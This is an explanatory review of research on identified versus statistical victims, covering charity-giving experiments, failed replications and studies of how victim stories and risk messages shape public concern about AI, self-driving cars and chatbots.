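# Identifiable Victims and Emotional Appeals in the Debate over AI

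## Identified lives, statistical lives and how both enter arguments about AI

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often cite either a particular person whom a system has harmed or helped, or a number of people it can be expected to harm or help. At a US Senate hearing on self-driving cars on 4 February 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell named Jeffrey Nissen, a Washington State motorcyclist who died in 2024 when Tesla's Autopilot failed to recognise his stopped motorcycle, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Autonomous Vehicles*. Mauricio Peña (2026), chief safety officer of the robotaxi company Waymo, told the same committee in *Written Testimony* that Waymo's cars had ten times fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers over the same mileage.

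Neither statement is strictly a reply to the other. Autopilot needs a human driver to supervise it and Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, so it would be wrong to use Waymo's good record to defend Tesla or Nissen's death to criticise Waymo. Yet both statements bore on how Congress should regulate automated driving, so a listener had to weigh a man's death against a ratio.

### Schelling's distinction

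The economist Thomas Schelling described the difference between identified and statistical lives in a 1968 essay, "The Life You Save May Be Your Own". *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) opens with the passage. In Schelling's example, a six-year-old girl needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, and strangers flood the post office with coins for her. But when Massachusetts hospitals will decline without a sales tax, causing a few more preventable deaths, hardly anyone offers money.

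The girl is an identified life, a known person whom some event or decision will harm or save. The patient who would die in the run-down hospital is a statistical life, one of a number of people whom analysts expect a hazard or policy to harm or save, though no one can say who they will be.

*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) gives an example in which cleaner air lowers the risk of early death by one in 500,000 for each of a city's one million residents. That means two fewer expected deaths, though no resident will ever learn that they were one of the two people saved. Economists value this gain by asking what people would pay for the small cut in risk and dividing that amount by the size of the cut. If each resident would pay $20, a statistical life in that city is worth $20 × 500,000, or $10 million. Governments use such values to judge road-safety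 and air-pollution measures.

The idea followed a military dispute over the value of pilots' lives. In 1950, Banzhaf recounts, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a think tank working for the US Air Force, recommended attacking the Soviet Union with swarms of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes. Their calculation gave no weight to the crews' lives. Air Force commanders, many of them former pilots, were furious. Schelling's student Jack Carlson later suggested that the Air Force valued pilots so highly because its decision-makers identified with them.

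According to a summary on Econlib, an economics website, Schelling held that it is not economically irrational for a community to spend millions to rescue a trapped miner but refuse to spend $200,000 on a guardrail that would save one life a year. His reason was that abandoning a known person in distress is different from accepting a small risk on the road.

### Four possible causes

The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to give more help or concern to an identified victim than to statistical victims in the same need. The standard example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in 1987 and whose family received over $700,000 in donations. A case like McClure's differs from a statistical risk in several ways at once, and Jenni and Loewenstein set out four that might explain the response.

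One possible explanation for the identifiable victim effect is vividness, since the public sees the child's picture and hears from her parents. A second is certainty, because an identified victim will usually die unless somebody acts, whereas statistical deaths are only probable. A third is the share of the reference group at risk, meaning the group of people we count the victims against. If 120 passengers die in a plane crash, they are 120 out of the 120 on board, or 120 out of the millions who fly. McClure was one out of one. The last is timing, as rescuers decide after the accident (*ex post*), while a safety board decides before it (*ex ante*).

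Real cases combine these features, so Jenni and Loewenstein wrote pairs of scenarios that differed, as far as possible, in only one feature. In their first study, 86 people rated how important it was to act in each scenario. For the second study, they gave new scenarios to 121 adults at Pittsburgh airport.

| Proposed cause | Paired scenarios in the first study | Raters favouring the predicted scenario / the other / neither | Second study |
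|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | An injured young secretary on her way to visit her parents, or an injured "person" | 8 / 13 / 64 | No reliable difference |
| Certainty | Ten sure deaths from contaminated yogurt, or a 1% risk of death for each of 1,000 buyers | 26 / 6 / 54 | No reliable difference |
| Share of the reference group | Saving 25 of the 25 people killed each year at one interchange, or 25 of 50,000 killed nationwide | 44 / 13 / 29 | Predicted direction, *p* < .06 |
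| Order of decision and harm | Finding someone already exposed to a pesticide, or someone about to be | 12 / 24 / 50 | No reliable difference |

The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature made no difference. Researchers conventionally require a value below .05, which the second result for the reference group just misses. Still, the reference group was the only one of the four features to have an effect of any strength in the predicted direction in both studies. The effect also held when a separate group of 41 people saw the scenarios side by side and could tell that the number of lives was equal. Of these, 21 preferred saving 25 people out of 25, and three preferred saving 25 out of 50,000. In the same kind of comparison, the preference for preventing deaths that were certain shrank to 11 against 8. Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the share of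 the reference group saved was the major cause, and perhaps the only one.

Two modest questionnaires cannot support that conclusion. Jenni and Loewenstein conceded that a programme that ends all deaths at one interchange may simply look more effective, or more believable, than one that slightly reduces a national total. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports that later experiments also held the reference group constant and still found more giving to identified victims. In the second study, a photograph of the victim did not reliably raise concern. This is perhaps the more surprising result, since vividness is the explanation most people give.

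The reference group matters in disputes about AI because advocates can choose it. They can describe Nissen as the one motorcyclist in front of one car, or as one of the nearly 40,000 people who die on American roads in a year.

### Effect size, confidence interval and replication

A *p* value does not measure how large a difference is, so researchers also report an effect size. A common one is *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the usual measure of how widely individuals vary around their average. In one experiment by Small and colleagues, people who had just earned five dollars gave a hunger charity $2.12 on average after reading about one girl and $1.21 after reading facts about the food crisis. The difference is 91 cents and the standard deviation is about $1.91, so *d* is a little under 0.5. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small,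 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With bell-shaped data, a *d* of 0.5 puts the average member of the higher group above 69% of the lower group. At 0.2 the figure is 58%, compared with 50% if the groups had the same average.

Any such figure comes from a sample and would differ in another sample. Researchers calculate a 95% confidence interval by a method that, over many repetitions of the study, would produce a range containing the true value 95% of the time. For the charity experiment, with about 120 participants, the interval around the 91-cent gap runs from roughly 20 cents to $1.60. In units of *d*, that is about 0.1 to 0.8, so the experiment alone does not establish whether the effect is trivial or large. Waymo's charts of crash rates show the same kind of interval.

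Replication means running a study again on new people to see whether the result returns. In Jenni and Loewenstein's work, certainty mattered to raters in the first study but not in the second. They had also changed the scenario, from yogurt to children suffocating on plastic wrapping, so the new wording might explain the failure even if the original finding was sound. A direct replication keeps the original procedure, usually with a larger sample, which makes a failure harder to attribute to changes in the study. Some charity experiments have not passed a direct replication.

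### Feelings about one, many and the technology itself

The identifiable victim effect is easy to confuse with the singularity effect and psychic numbing. The singularity effect is the reported finding that identification raises giving for one victim but not for a group. For example, a name and photograph help an appeal for one sick child, but adding names and photographs to an appeal for eight does little. Psychic numbing, also called compassion fade, is the weakening of feeling per person as the number of victims grows. A reader upset by one death in a flood is not a thousand times more upset by a thousand deaths. Numbing can happen without any identified victim, so evidence for one of these effects is not automatically evidence for another.

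Two further terms describe how people judge a hazard, not how they sympathise with its victims. The affect heuristic is the tendency to judge a thing's risks and benefits from one overall good or bad feeling about it, so that someone who dislikes chatbots rates them as both dangerous and useless. The availability heuristic is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. After a week of news about one robotaxi crash, for example, a viewer may think robotaxis crash all the time.

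Moral framing means presenting an issue as a matter of a particular value, such as care, fairness, liberty or loyalty. A senator can present a chatbot bill as protection for children, which appeals to care, and an opponent can present the same bill as a limit on what adults may read, which appeals to liberty. Both can make their arguments without citing a victim, though citing one makes them more persuasive.

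### Who uses stories and who uses numbers

Families have become prominent in the campaign to regulate chatbots. *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* (CBS News, 2026) concerns the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. They say a chatbot guided him to the decision. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) covers state legislation and Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

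Enthusiasts can also name individuals. The New York Times reported in March 2025 on Joseph Coates, who had a rare blood disorder and recovered after a doctor tried a drug combination that an AI model had suggested. Enthusiasts can cite totals too, such as Waymo's (2026) estimate that its cars have prevented 841 crashes that would have injured someone.

Both camps also invoke people who do not exist yet. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations from being born. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published the same year, the investor Marc Andreessen looked forward to a population of 50 billion or more, living on abundant intelligence and energy.

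| | Identified | Statistical | Not yet existing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Adam Raine, whose parents hold a chatbot responsible for his death | 65 deaths that safety advocates link to Tesla's automated technologies | The generations that extinction would prevent |
| Benefit | Joseph Coates, who recovered on a treatment that an AI model suggested | 841 injury-causing crashes that Waymo estimates it prevented | The additional billions in Andreessen's forecast |

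Both rows have entries in every column, and individual speakers move between columns. Cantwell named Nissen moments after citing the 65 deaths. A company that relies on statistics can also face stories about individual victims. The day before the hearing, *Waymo to defend self-driving safety record, warn on China* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that federal agencies were investigating Waymo after one of its vehicles struck a child near an elementary school. The same pattern appears outside AI. Jenni and Loewenstein point out that in the American debate of the 1990s over life sentences for third offences, supporters talked about people whom repeat offenders had attacked, and opponents talked about fairly harmless people facing life in prison.

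Even among statistical lives, some people are easier to identify than others. A determined reporter could find out who the 65 people were whose deaths advocates count against Tesla. Nobody could identify the people spared by Waymo's 841 avoided crashes, because those crashes did not happen. A technology that prevents harm therefore has identifiable victims but no identifiable beneficiaries, while one that cures disease can produce a grateful patient, such as Coates. Jenni and Loewenstein saw a similar imbalance over the North American Free Trade Agreement, whose opponents could identify workers about to lose their jobs while its supporters could only forecast new ones. Which side has the better stories thus depends partly on what the technology does, and the advantage can change sides when the argument moves from cars to medicine.

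Stories told by either side leave out two things people need to make a decision. The first is the base rate, which is how often something happens in the whole population concerned. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) gives 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.28 for Waymo, and nobody could work out either figure from a single crash. The second is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the technology or the rule under discussion. The counterfactual question in Nissen's case is whether a driver without Autopilot would have seen the motorcycle, and in Coates's case it is whether his doctors would have found another treatment.

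Statistical claims also depend on a counterfactual, which is easier to overlook than in individual cases. Waymo estimates its crash reductions by comparing its own record with the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas where it operates. The estimate's accuracy depends on which roads and drivers are used for the comparison.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith used both kinds of appeal at the Senate hearing, but his testimony offered little support to either side. Smith (2026), in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, described a three-year-old in hospital crying for his mother, whom a drunk driver had killed, and then cited the roughly 100 Americans who die in traffic every day. He argued that other wealthy countries have cut their road deaths without fleets of automated vehicles, and that Americans are dying because they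 are careless about road safety in general. An advocate of driverless cars could have told the same story to argue for the technology.

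## What charity experiments found and what failed to replicate

Most of the evidence for the identifiable victim effect comes from experiments in which people decide how much of a few dollars to donate. In the best-known ones, published between 2003 and 2007, donors sometimes gave more than twice as much to an identified victim as to unidentified ones. Later experiments with far more participants have mostly found a tiny difference or none.

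### The original experiments

A name or a photograph tells donors something about a victim, such as her age, and they may be responding to that information rather than to her being a particular person. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by telling donors nothing about the recipient. In their laboratory study, 76 students each started with $10 in tokens, and half then lost it all in a card draw. Each student who kept the money could share it with one of the losers, identified only by a number. Students who drew this number before deciding how much to give shared $3.42 on average, while those who drew it just after deciding shared $2.12.

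That is a *d* of about 0.6, a surprisingly large effect for such a slight change. But Small and Loewenstein assigned whole sessions of students to one condition or the other, so anything unusual about a session could have affected the result.

In a later experiment at Pittsburgh's airport and shopping centres, 234 people earned $5 for filling out a survey and then read a letter from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity. The letter described four families who needed a home. In one version the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house, and in the other it was about to choose. Neither version identified the family. People gave an average of $2.93 when the family had already been chosen and $2.33 when it had not. The effect was small (*d* of about 0.26), and the *p* value of .05 was right at the conventional limit for significance.

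Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked 247 students at the Hebrew University what they would give towards a life-saving drug that cost 1.5 million shekels, then about $300,000. Some students read that the money would save one sick child, and others that the same total would save eight. Students who learned one child's age and name and saw a picture offered 84 shekels on average, against 47 for a child they knew nothing about. For eight children, the average was 43 shekels with all the details and 44 without. Identification therefore raised offers for one child but not for a group, a pattern called the singularity effect.

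The full results are less consistent, because students who learned only the single child's age offered an average of 26 shekels, less than those who learned nothing. Each condition had about 30 students and their offers varied greatly, so a few generous people could change an average a lot.

Those offers were also hypothetical. In a companion paper, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), Kogut and Ritov reported an experiment with real money. The 153 students, who had just earned 20 shekels each, gave an average of 10.7 to one identified child and 5.0 to a group of eight identified children. Names and pictures lowered gifts to the group. But when students had to choose between helping the one child and helping the eight, they favoured the eight. Donors apparently give more to a single child when they have nothing to compare her with, not because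 they believe one life matters more than eight. People who read a news story about one victim usually have no such comparison.

The most famous of these experiments is the hunger-charity study by Small and colleagues. Some donors saw a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali, and read her story. Others read statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Half the donors had first read a lesson about the identifiable victim effect. Among those who had not, the average gift was $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 for the statistical victims, a wider gap than in the overall averages.

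In another experiment, with 159 people, Small and colleagues added a third condition in which donors saw Rokia's picture and story together with the figures. People who saw both gave $1.43, compared with $2.38 for Rokia alone and $1.14 for the figures alone.

However, Rokia's appeal differed from the statistical one in more than identification. Hart, Lane and Chinn point out in *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) that it had a photograph, told a story, was only about a child and explained that the money would go to her. The statistical appeal was a list of facts with no picture, covered adults as well as children and did not explain how a gift would help. Donors may have given more to Rokia simply because they liked knowing where the money was going.

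### Teaching donors about the effect

Half the donors read a few sentences explaining that people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics. The lesson contrasted the donations for Jessica McClure with the weak response to thousands of expected deaths in car accidents. It made donors more consistent by making them less generous to Rokia. Those who read it gave her $1.36, compared with $2.83 from those who didn't. Gifts to the statistical victims hardly changed, at $1.26 with the lesson and $1.17 without it.

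Some donors may have taken the lesson that people give "more" to identified victims to mean that they give "too much", and cut their gifts to please the researchers. Small and colleagues tested this with 99 new participants, half of whom read instead that people give less to statistical victims. The wording made no reliable difference, and average gifts in all four groups were between $1.00 and $1.43. But everyone in this follow-up read some version of the lesson, so it could not confirm that the lesson itself reduces giving.

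In their last experiment, Small and colleagues gave no lesson. Before seeing the appeal, 165 people either did some arithmetic, such as working out how far an object travels in 360 seconds, or wrote down their feelings about words like "baby". People who had done the arithmetic gave Rokia $1.19, compared with $2.34 from those who had described their feelings. Gifts to the statistical victims were about $1.50 either way. Small and colleagues concluded that calculation weakens existing sympathy, and that sympathy for statistical victims is hard to create.

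The paper's direct evidence about sympathy is weaker than its evidence about donations. In the first experiment, donors' ratings of how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt did not differ reliably between conditions. Ratings and donations were more closely correlated among people who saw Rokia without the lesson (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39), but with about 30 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

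Small and colleagues were careful about treating the lesson as a cure for a bias. They argued that there is no correct amount to give, so nobody can show that donors give Rokia too much or the millions too little, only that donors are inconsistent. They also suggested that an appeal about one child might be a reasonable second best if it raises more money in total than any other.

Thinking about numbers can sometimes lead people to give more to a group. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) asked Americans to imagine a request for Christmas presents for 20 poor children. Some people were first asked what they would give to one child, which invites them to multiply. They then offered an average of $90 for all 20, while people asked only about the whole group offered $47.

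For disputes about AI, the Rokia results would imply that a company answering a story about one dead teenager with reassuring statistics might reduce concern for the teenager without increasing concern for the people in the statistics. But the finding that teaching people about the identifiable victim effect removed the gap in giving between identified and statistical victims is no more secure than the effect itself, because it depends on that gap being real.

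### Pooling the results

A meta-analysis combines many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to larger studies. In 2016 Lee and Feeley published one covering 41 effects from 22 experiments. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, give its result as a correlation of .05 between identification and helping, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.10. If helping follows a bell curve, the average person who saw an identified victim would be more helpful than 54% of those who did not. Lee and Feeley found the effect reliable mainly for a single victim, and in appeals with features such as a photograph of a poor child who was not to blame for being poor.

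Even 0.10 may be too high because of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results and leave null ones unpublished. Suppose the true *d* is 0.10 and a team compares two groups of 60 people. The difference will reach the conventional threshold of *p* < .05 only if their sample shows a *d* of about 0.36 or more, over three times the true value. That will happen less than one time in ten. If only the teams that get such a result publish, averaging the published studies will overestimate the effect.

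Majumder and colleagues report that Maier, Wong and Feldman found moderate evidence of publication bias in Lee and Feeley's data. After correcting for it, they estimated a correlation of .002. They also calculated a Bayes factor, finding the data about 15 times as probable if identification has no effect as if it has one.

*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a post on the Replication Index website, argues that this kind of correction pulls estimates towards zero twice. It first assumes that any real effect is probably modest, then averages the result with a model in which the effect is exactly zero. On this view, an estimate near zero does not by itself show that the true average is near zero.

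The warning about the .002 figure is fair, but the case for a very small effect does not depend on that figure. The three most statistically powerful studies in Lee and Feeley's collection all had results close to zero before any correction. One of them had 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004.

### Running the experiments again

Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated the Rokia experiment and found no identifiable victim effect. Whether the victim was identified explained none of the variation in gifts to three decimal places, with a confidence interval reaching up to 0.3%. Majumder and colleagues then repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study, in which 112 students had said what they would give to one sick child or to eight. They registered their plan in advance so they could not choose a flattering analysis later, and recruited 2,003 Americans online. After exclusions, 1,835 remained,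 including 930 in the four conditions that matched the original.

| Who needed the drug | Kogut and Ritov's average (shekels) | Majumder and colleagues' average (dollars, out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One child, with name, age and picture | 52.96 | 2.75 |
| One child, no details | 36.06 | 2.85 |
| Eight children, with names, ages and pictures | 29.95 | 2.72 |
| Eight children, no details | 45.37 | 2.70 |

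In the new data, the four averages are almost the same. The *d* for identifying a single child was −0.05 (confidence interval −0.23 to 0.13), compared with 0.62 (0.07 to 1.16) in the original study. These intervals overlap slightly, and both include Lee and Feeley's 0.10. The Rokia replication is also consistent with an effect of that size, since 0.3% of the variation corresponds to a *d* of about 0.11. The replications are strong evidence against the large effects in the original papers, but they can't distinguish a very small effect from none.

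Defenders of the effect can point to several differences between the old and new experiments. One is that Majumder and colleagues used imaginary money, but so did the study they were repeating, and real money does not reliably bring the effect back. Majumder and colleagues list a 2022 study by Moche and colleagues among recent mixed findings. Its Swedish participants showed some sign of a singularity effect in what they said they would give, but none in what they gave. Hart and colleagues cite work by Lesner and Rasmussen on letters mailed to potential donors, where an identifiable victim did no better than statistics.

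A more serious complaint is that the new participants could offer only whole dollars from zero to five, while Kogut and Ritov let students name any sum. Many chose the maximum, which could have hidden a difference above five dollars. However, the scale was sensitive enough to show a different effect. In extra conditions, Majumder and colleagues described the identified children as American or Russian, and the American participants offered less to the Russian children, with a *d* of 0.24. A singularity effect as large as the original should therefore have been visible too.

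The new participants were also Americans working online rather than Israeli students, and they saw slightly distorted pictures and different names. Any of these changes might have affected the result. But if the effect depends on undistorted photographs and a particular group of students, it doesn't help much in predicting how the public will respond to a story about a chatbot.

Some researchers have proposed that the effect depends on whether the victim belongs to the donor's own group, but the evidence is conflicting. Kogut and Ritov reported in 2007 that people were more willing to help a single identified victim from their own group. *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* describes a 2011 study by the same two researchers in which identifying one person reduced generosity towards the donor's own group and increased it towards outsiders. Without a rule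 for when each pattern should appear, researchers can use group membership to explain almost any result after the fact.

Some evidence still supports the effect. In *Neural Underpinnings of the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Genevsky, Vastfjall and colleagues combined brain scanning with requests for donations and found that people gave more to orphans when they saw photographs instead of silhouettes. But a photograph also shows expression and age, so the difference may not come from identity alone, a problem Small and Loewenstein had tried to avoid in 2003.

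FORRT's online atlas of replications gives a rough idea of the current record. Its entry for Kogut and Ritov's paper, *The "identified victim" effect*, lists one replication, by Majumder and colleagues. Its entry for the Rokia experiments by Small and colleagues also lists one, by Maier and colleagues. The atlas marks both replications as failed. Gilad Feldman, who worked on both, wrote in a 2024 peer review that he had come to the subject "hoping to find a solid phenomenon" and that the evidence had changed his views.

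The safest estimate is that identifying a victim changes small charitable gifts by at most a tenth of a standard deviation on average, and perhaps not at all. This is consistent with a real public response to Jessica McClure. Everyone in an experiment reads the appeal, whereas in 1987 television showed one child's predicament to millions of people who would never have read a table of childhood accidents. Stories may matter mainly because they get attention. Even that is uncertain, since Hart and colleagues also cite research by Scott Maier in which focusing on one person did little to make news readers comment on a story or share it.

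### From sympathy to support for a policy

Experiments on charitable giving are at best indirect evidence about support for regulation. The parents who testify about chatbots want a law rather than donations, and a person can feel sorry for a family and still oppose the bill it supports.

The best evidence that feelings can change without changing behaviour comes from Moche and colleagues, who ran five studies with 7,996 participants. In one study, 1,500 people considered the request for Christmas presents. Some also saw a picture of a child, with or without her story, and had to imagine in detail a child who got no present. They rated their distress at 4.6 to 4.9 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, against 3.9 for people who read only the basic request, but they did not offer reliably more money.

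In another of the studies, some participants read general information about a hospital that treats children with cancer. Others read a letter from the parents of a girl who had died of cancer, with her name and picture. The letter caused more distress, but its readers offered less to the hospital's 20 current patients, $56 on average compared with $71. Moche and colleagues had to discard offers above $500 after their usual method for handling extreme answers failed, so this result calls for some caution. A gift could help other children but not the girl in the letter. Many appeals about AI are similar, since a law on chatbots cannot help Adam Raine and better driver-assistance systems cannot help Jeffrey Nissen.

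In their first experiment, Hart and colleagues showed 924 American participants an appeal from an invented charity for poor single mothers. The appeal featured one woman, five women, statistics about millions, or one woman together with statistics. Participants rated their feelings, said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate, and gave their views on three bills to help single mothers or cut their benefits. The number of women made no reliable difference to any of these answers, but people were much more supportive of the policies when the mothers lived in the United States than when they lived in Kenya.

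Their second experiment, with 1,085 people, used the Rokia story and removed the differences they had criticised. The text was identical except that it described either Rokia or girls across Kenya, and the picture varied separately. Again, neither the text nor the picture had an effect, even on feelings. So this work is not evidence that a single story moves people emotionally without changing their politics.

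An older line of research suggests that stories about individuals can reduce support for a policy. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic framing in the news, which presents an issue through a particular person or event, from thematic framing, which presents the wider conditions and statistics. According to Hart and colleagues' summary of his work on poverty in the United States, people supported welfare more after seeing thematic reports. In an earlier experiment, Hart found that people supported climate policy more after reading about the danger to many polar bears than to one, but their willingness to save energy at home did not differ.

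The usual explanation is that a story about one person leads the audience to hold that person responsible. Someone who watches a report about an unemployed man may wonder why he doesn't look harder for work, whereas a national unemployment rate may make them think of the economy. Viewers of a report about a teenager and a chatbot might similarly ask where the parents were. But they might equally blame the company, because unlike poverty, a chatbot has a manufacturer. Studies of welfare and polar bears cannot settle which response is more likely, and Hart and colleagues did not find Iyengar's pattern when they tested for it with their own bills.

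### Anger at identified wrongdoers

Campaigners can identify a culprit as well as a victim. In *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein (2005) found that people punished an identified wrongdoer more than an equivalent unidentified one, even when identification told them nothing meaningful about the person. People also reported more anger at the identified wrongdoer, which statistically accounted for the harsher punishment. Small and Loewenstein proposed that identification strengthens feelings of any kind, including sympathy for victims and anger at offenders.

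If they are right, a campaign could win more support for penalties by naming a company's chief executive than by naming the company. But other experiments have found the opposite. Barak-Corren and Lewinsohn-Zamir (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, gave a total of 3,988 people accounts of alleged sexual harassment. Participants found the alleged offender more credible and less blameworthy when the account gave his first name, and fewer of them thought the case involved harassment. Giving the victim's first name brought no such advantage to the victim. Naming the accused in a disputed case may make him seem more human.

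These results could be reconciled if identification affects the person who suffered the offence differently from an outsider who judges it. *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment* is a plan for an experiment on this question, which Conry-Murray (2024) recommended after peer review in *Punishing Offenders*. Feldman, one of the reviewers, advised the researchers not to rely on the classic findings about offenders either, given what had happened to the research on victims.

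The comparison with company chiefs is loose in any case. Small and Loewenstein's method required identifying someone without conveying any real information about them, but the head of an AI company is usually a public figure with a reputation, a fortune and a record of statements about safety. Naming such a person gives the audience many reasons for anger or admiration that an experiment with anonymous strangers excludes. It also implies that the executive was personally responsible, which may be true of a decision to release a product early but false of a fault nobody at the company knew about.

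## Experiments with messages about AI, on people and on language models

People who tell Adam Raine's story usually want listeners to worry, sign a petition or back a bill rather than donate. A few recent studies have measured such responses to messages about AI. In these studies, telling a story through one victim made little or no difference, and the choice of topic seemed to matter more. Other researchers have run the charity experiments on the language models behind chatbots, which people also consult about politics.

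### One victim or statistics

Tabi Ward's honours project is the closest test of victim stories about AI. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues describe writing short stories about risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each risk had one version about an individual victim and another that used statistics to show the scale of the problem. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts, and the researchers edited them to be similar in length and tone. Then 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

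Concern rose whichever story people read, but it ended up 0.06 points higher among those who read about one victim than among those who read statistics (*p* = .016). In a sample of this size, that *p* value corresponds to a *d* of about 0.11 at most, which is about the same as the average effect Lee and Feeley found in charity experiments before any correction for publication bias. This is a single result and still needs to be replicated.

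Readers also rated how vivid the story they read was and how controllable the risk seemed. Vividness statistically accounted for about two-thirds of the difference in concern, while perceived control accounted for almost none. Ward and colleagues concluded that a victim makes people more concerned by making the risk more vivid, though Jenni and Loewenstein had not found that vividness played this role.

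But Ward's team varied the victim and only measured vividness. People may call a story vivid because it has already worried them. To test whether vividness causes worry, an experimenter would have to write vivid and dull versions of both kinds of story.

The most compelling story was about one victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only one the researchers set in the future; the others resembled real news reports. An invented death thus moved readers more than harms that have already happened to people, which counts against using emotional force as a rough guide to evidence. But a nerve agent is also much more frightening than a biased camera, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the future setting from the effect of the more frightening threat.

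The experiment by Ward and colleagues measured participants' concern but not the accuracy of their beliefs. One reader of the study objected that concern is worth aiming for only if people have also understood something true. Ward and colleagues declined to say whether raising concern was good, and suggested that the television series *Chernobyl* may have gone too far in frightening people about nuclear power. The experiment could have tested accuracy by asking participants how often each harm happens, or how likely it is in the next ten years, and comparing their answers with the available records. Without such a question, a rise in concern could mean that people had corrected a complacent view or acquired an exaggerated one.

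Another reader doubted that the finding applied to warnings that AI might escape human control, because in their experience very specific accounts of the catastrophe backfire. This is plausible, since each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described, and gives a sceptic one more thing to reject.

### A contest between messages

Ward's team compared two ways of describing the same risk, but campaigners also have to choose which risk to talk about. To test that choice, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and their paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argues for mobilising the public over AI risk.

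The survey used maximum difference scaling, a best-worst method. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the messages at random. The person chose the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. In the simplest version of the scoring, a message that people choose as best in 40% of its appearances and as worst in 15% scores 25, and one that they choose equally often as best and worst scores zero.

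This method keeps respondents from calling everything important, as they often do when they rate messages one by one. But it yields only a ranking, so it can't show how many of the 18 messages, if any, would move people to act. The study had no comparison group that saw no messages, and nobody checked whether anyone later signed or wrote anything.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, so the theme's success did not depend on a single message. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, particularly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six.

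The jobs message's lead may overstate how much political action it would prompt. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants cared a great deal about employment but rarely saw it as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who sincerely picks the jobs message as the most likely to make them act might therefore retrain instead of writing to Congress.

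One mental health message was a first-person story whose speaker called AI "a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real". It did so badly that it pulled down the average for the mental health theme, while the other two messages in the theme averaged about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues took this as a sign that concrete risks work better than vivid stories with no connection to the listener's life.

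This need not contradict Ward's result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Ward's study compared a whole story about a victim with statistics about the same risk. The therapist line is one sentence from an anonymous speaker, which begins by praising the product and leaves the harm vague. It also competed against messages about other subjects. An identified victim could add a little concern within each subject even if a story about confusion lost to a plain sentence about unemployment. Since only one line failed, its wording could explain the failure as well as its form.

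The ranking also does not cleanly separate the effect of a message's topic from the effect of its victim. People in the focus groups kept bringing up Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who also died by suicide. A general message about children may well have reminded survey respondents of the same two boys. If so, their stories helped the message even though it did not mention them. A better test would use several messages on each theme, half with a named person and half without, and compare them within the theme.

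Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for why existential risk did so badly. People push away reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay less attention to dangers unconnected to their own experience. They acknowledge that none of their data tests these mechanisms for AI. The first explanation fits poorly with Ward's study, where the most compelling story was about a lethal poison. The third is more promising, since nearly everybody has some experience with jobs and children.

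The paper also uses Google search data, which is weaker evidence about persuasion but better evidence about attention. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero after the 2023 statement on extinction and that year's international summit at Bletchley Park. They rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported Raine's death. People may search because they are curious about a news story, not because they want a law, and Trippenbach and colleagues call the data illustrative. Still, the pattern fits the charity research, which suggests that a single case matters mainly because it gets people's attention.

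### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract the public from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. If attention is limited, people who speak for future generations may be taking it from identifiable victims. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British.

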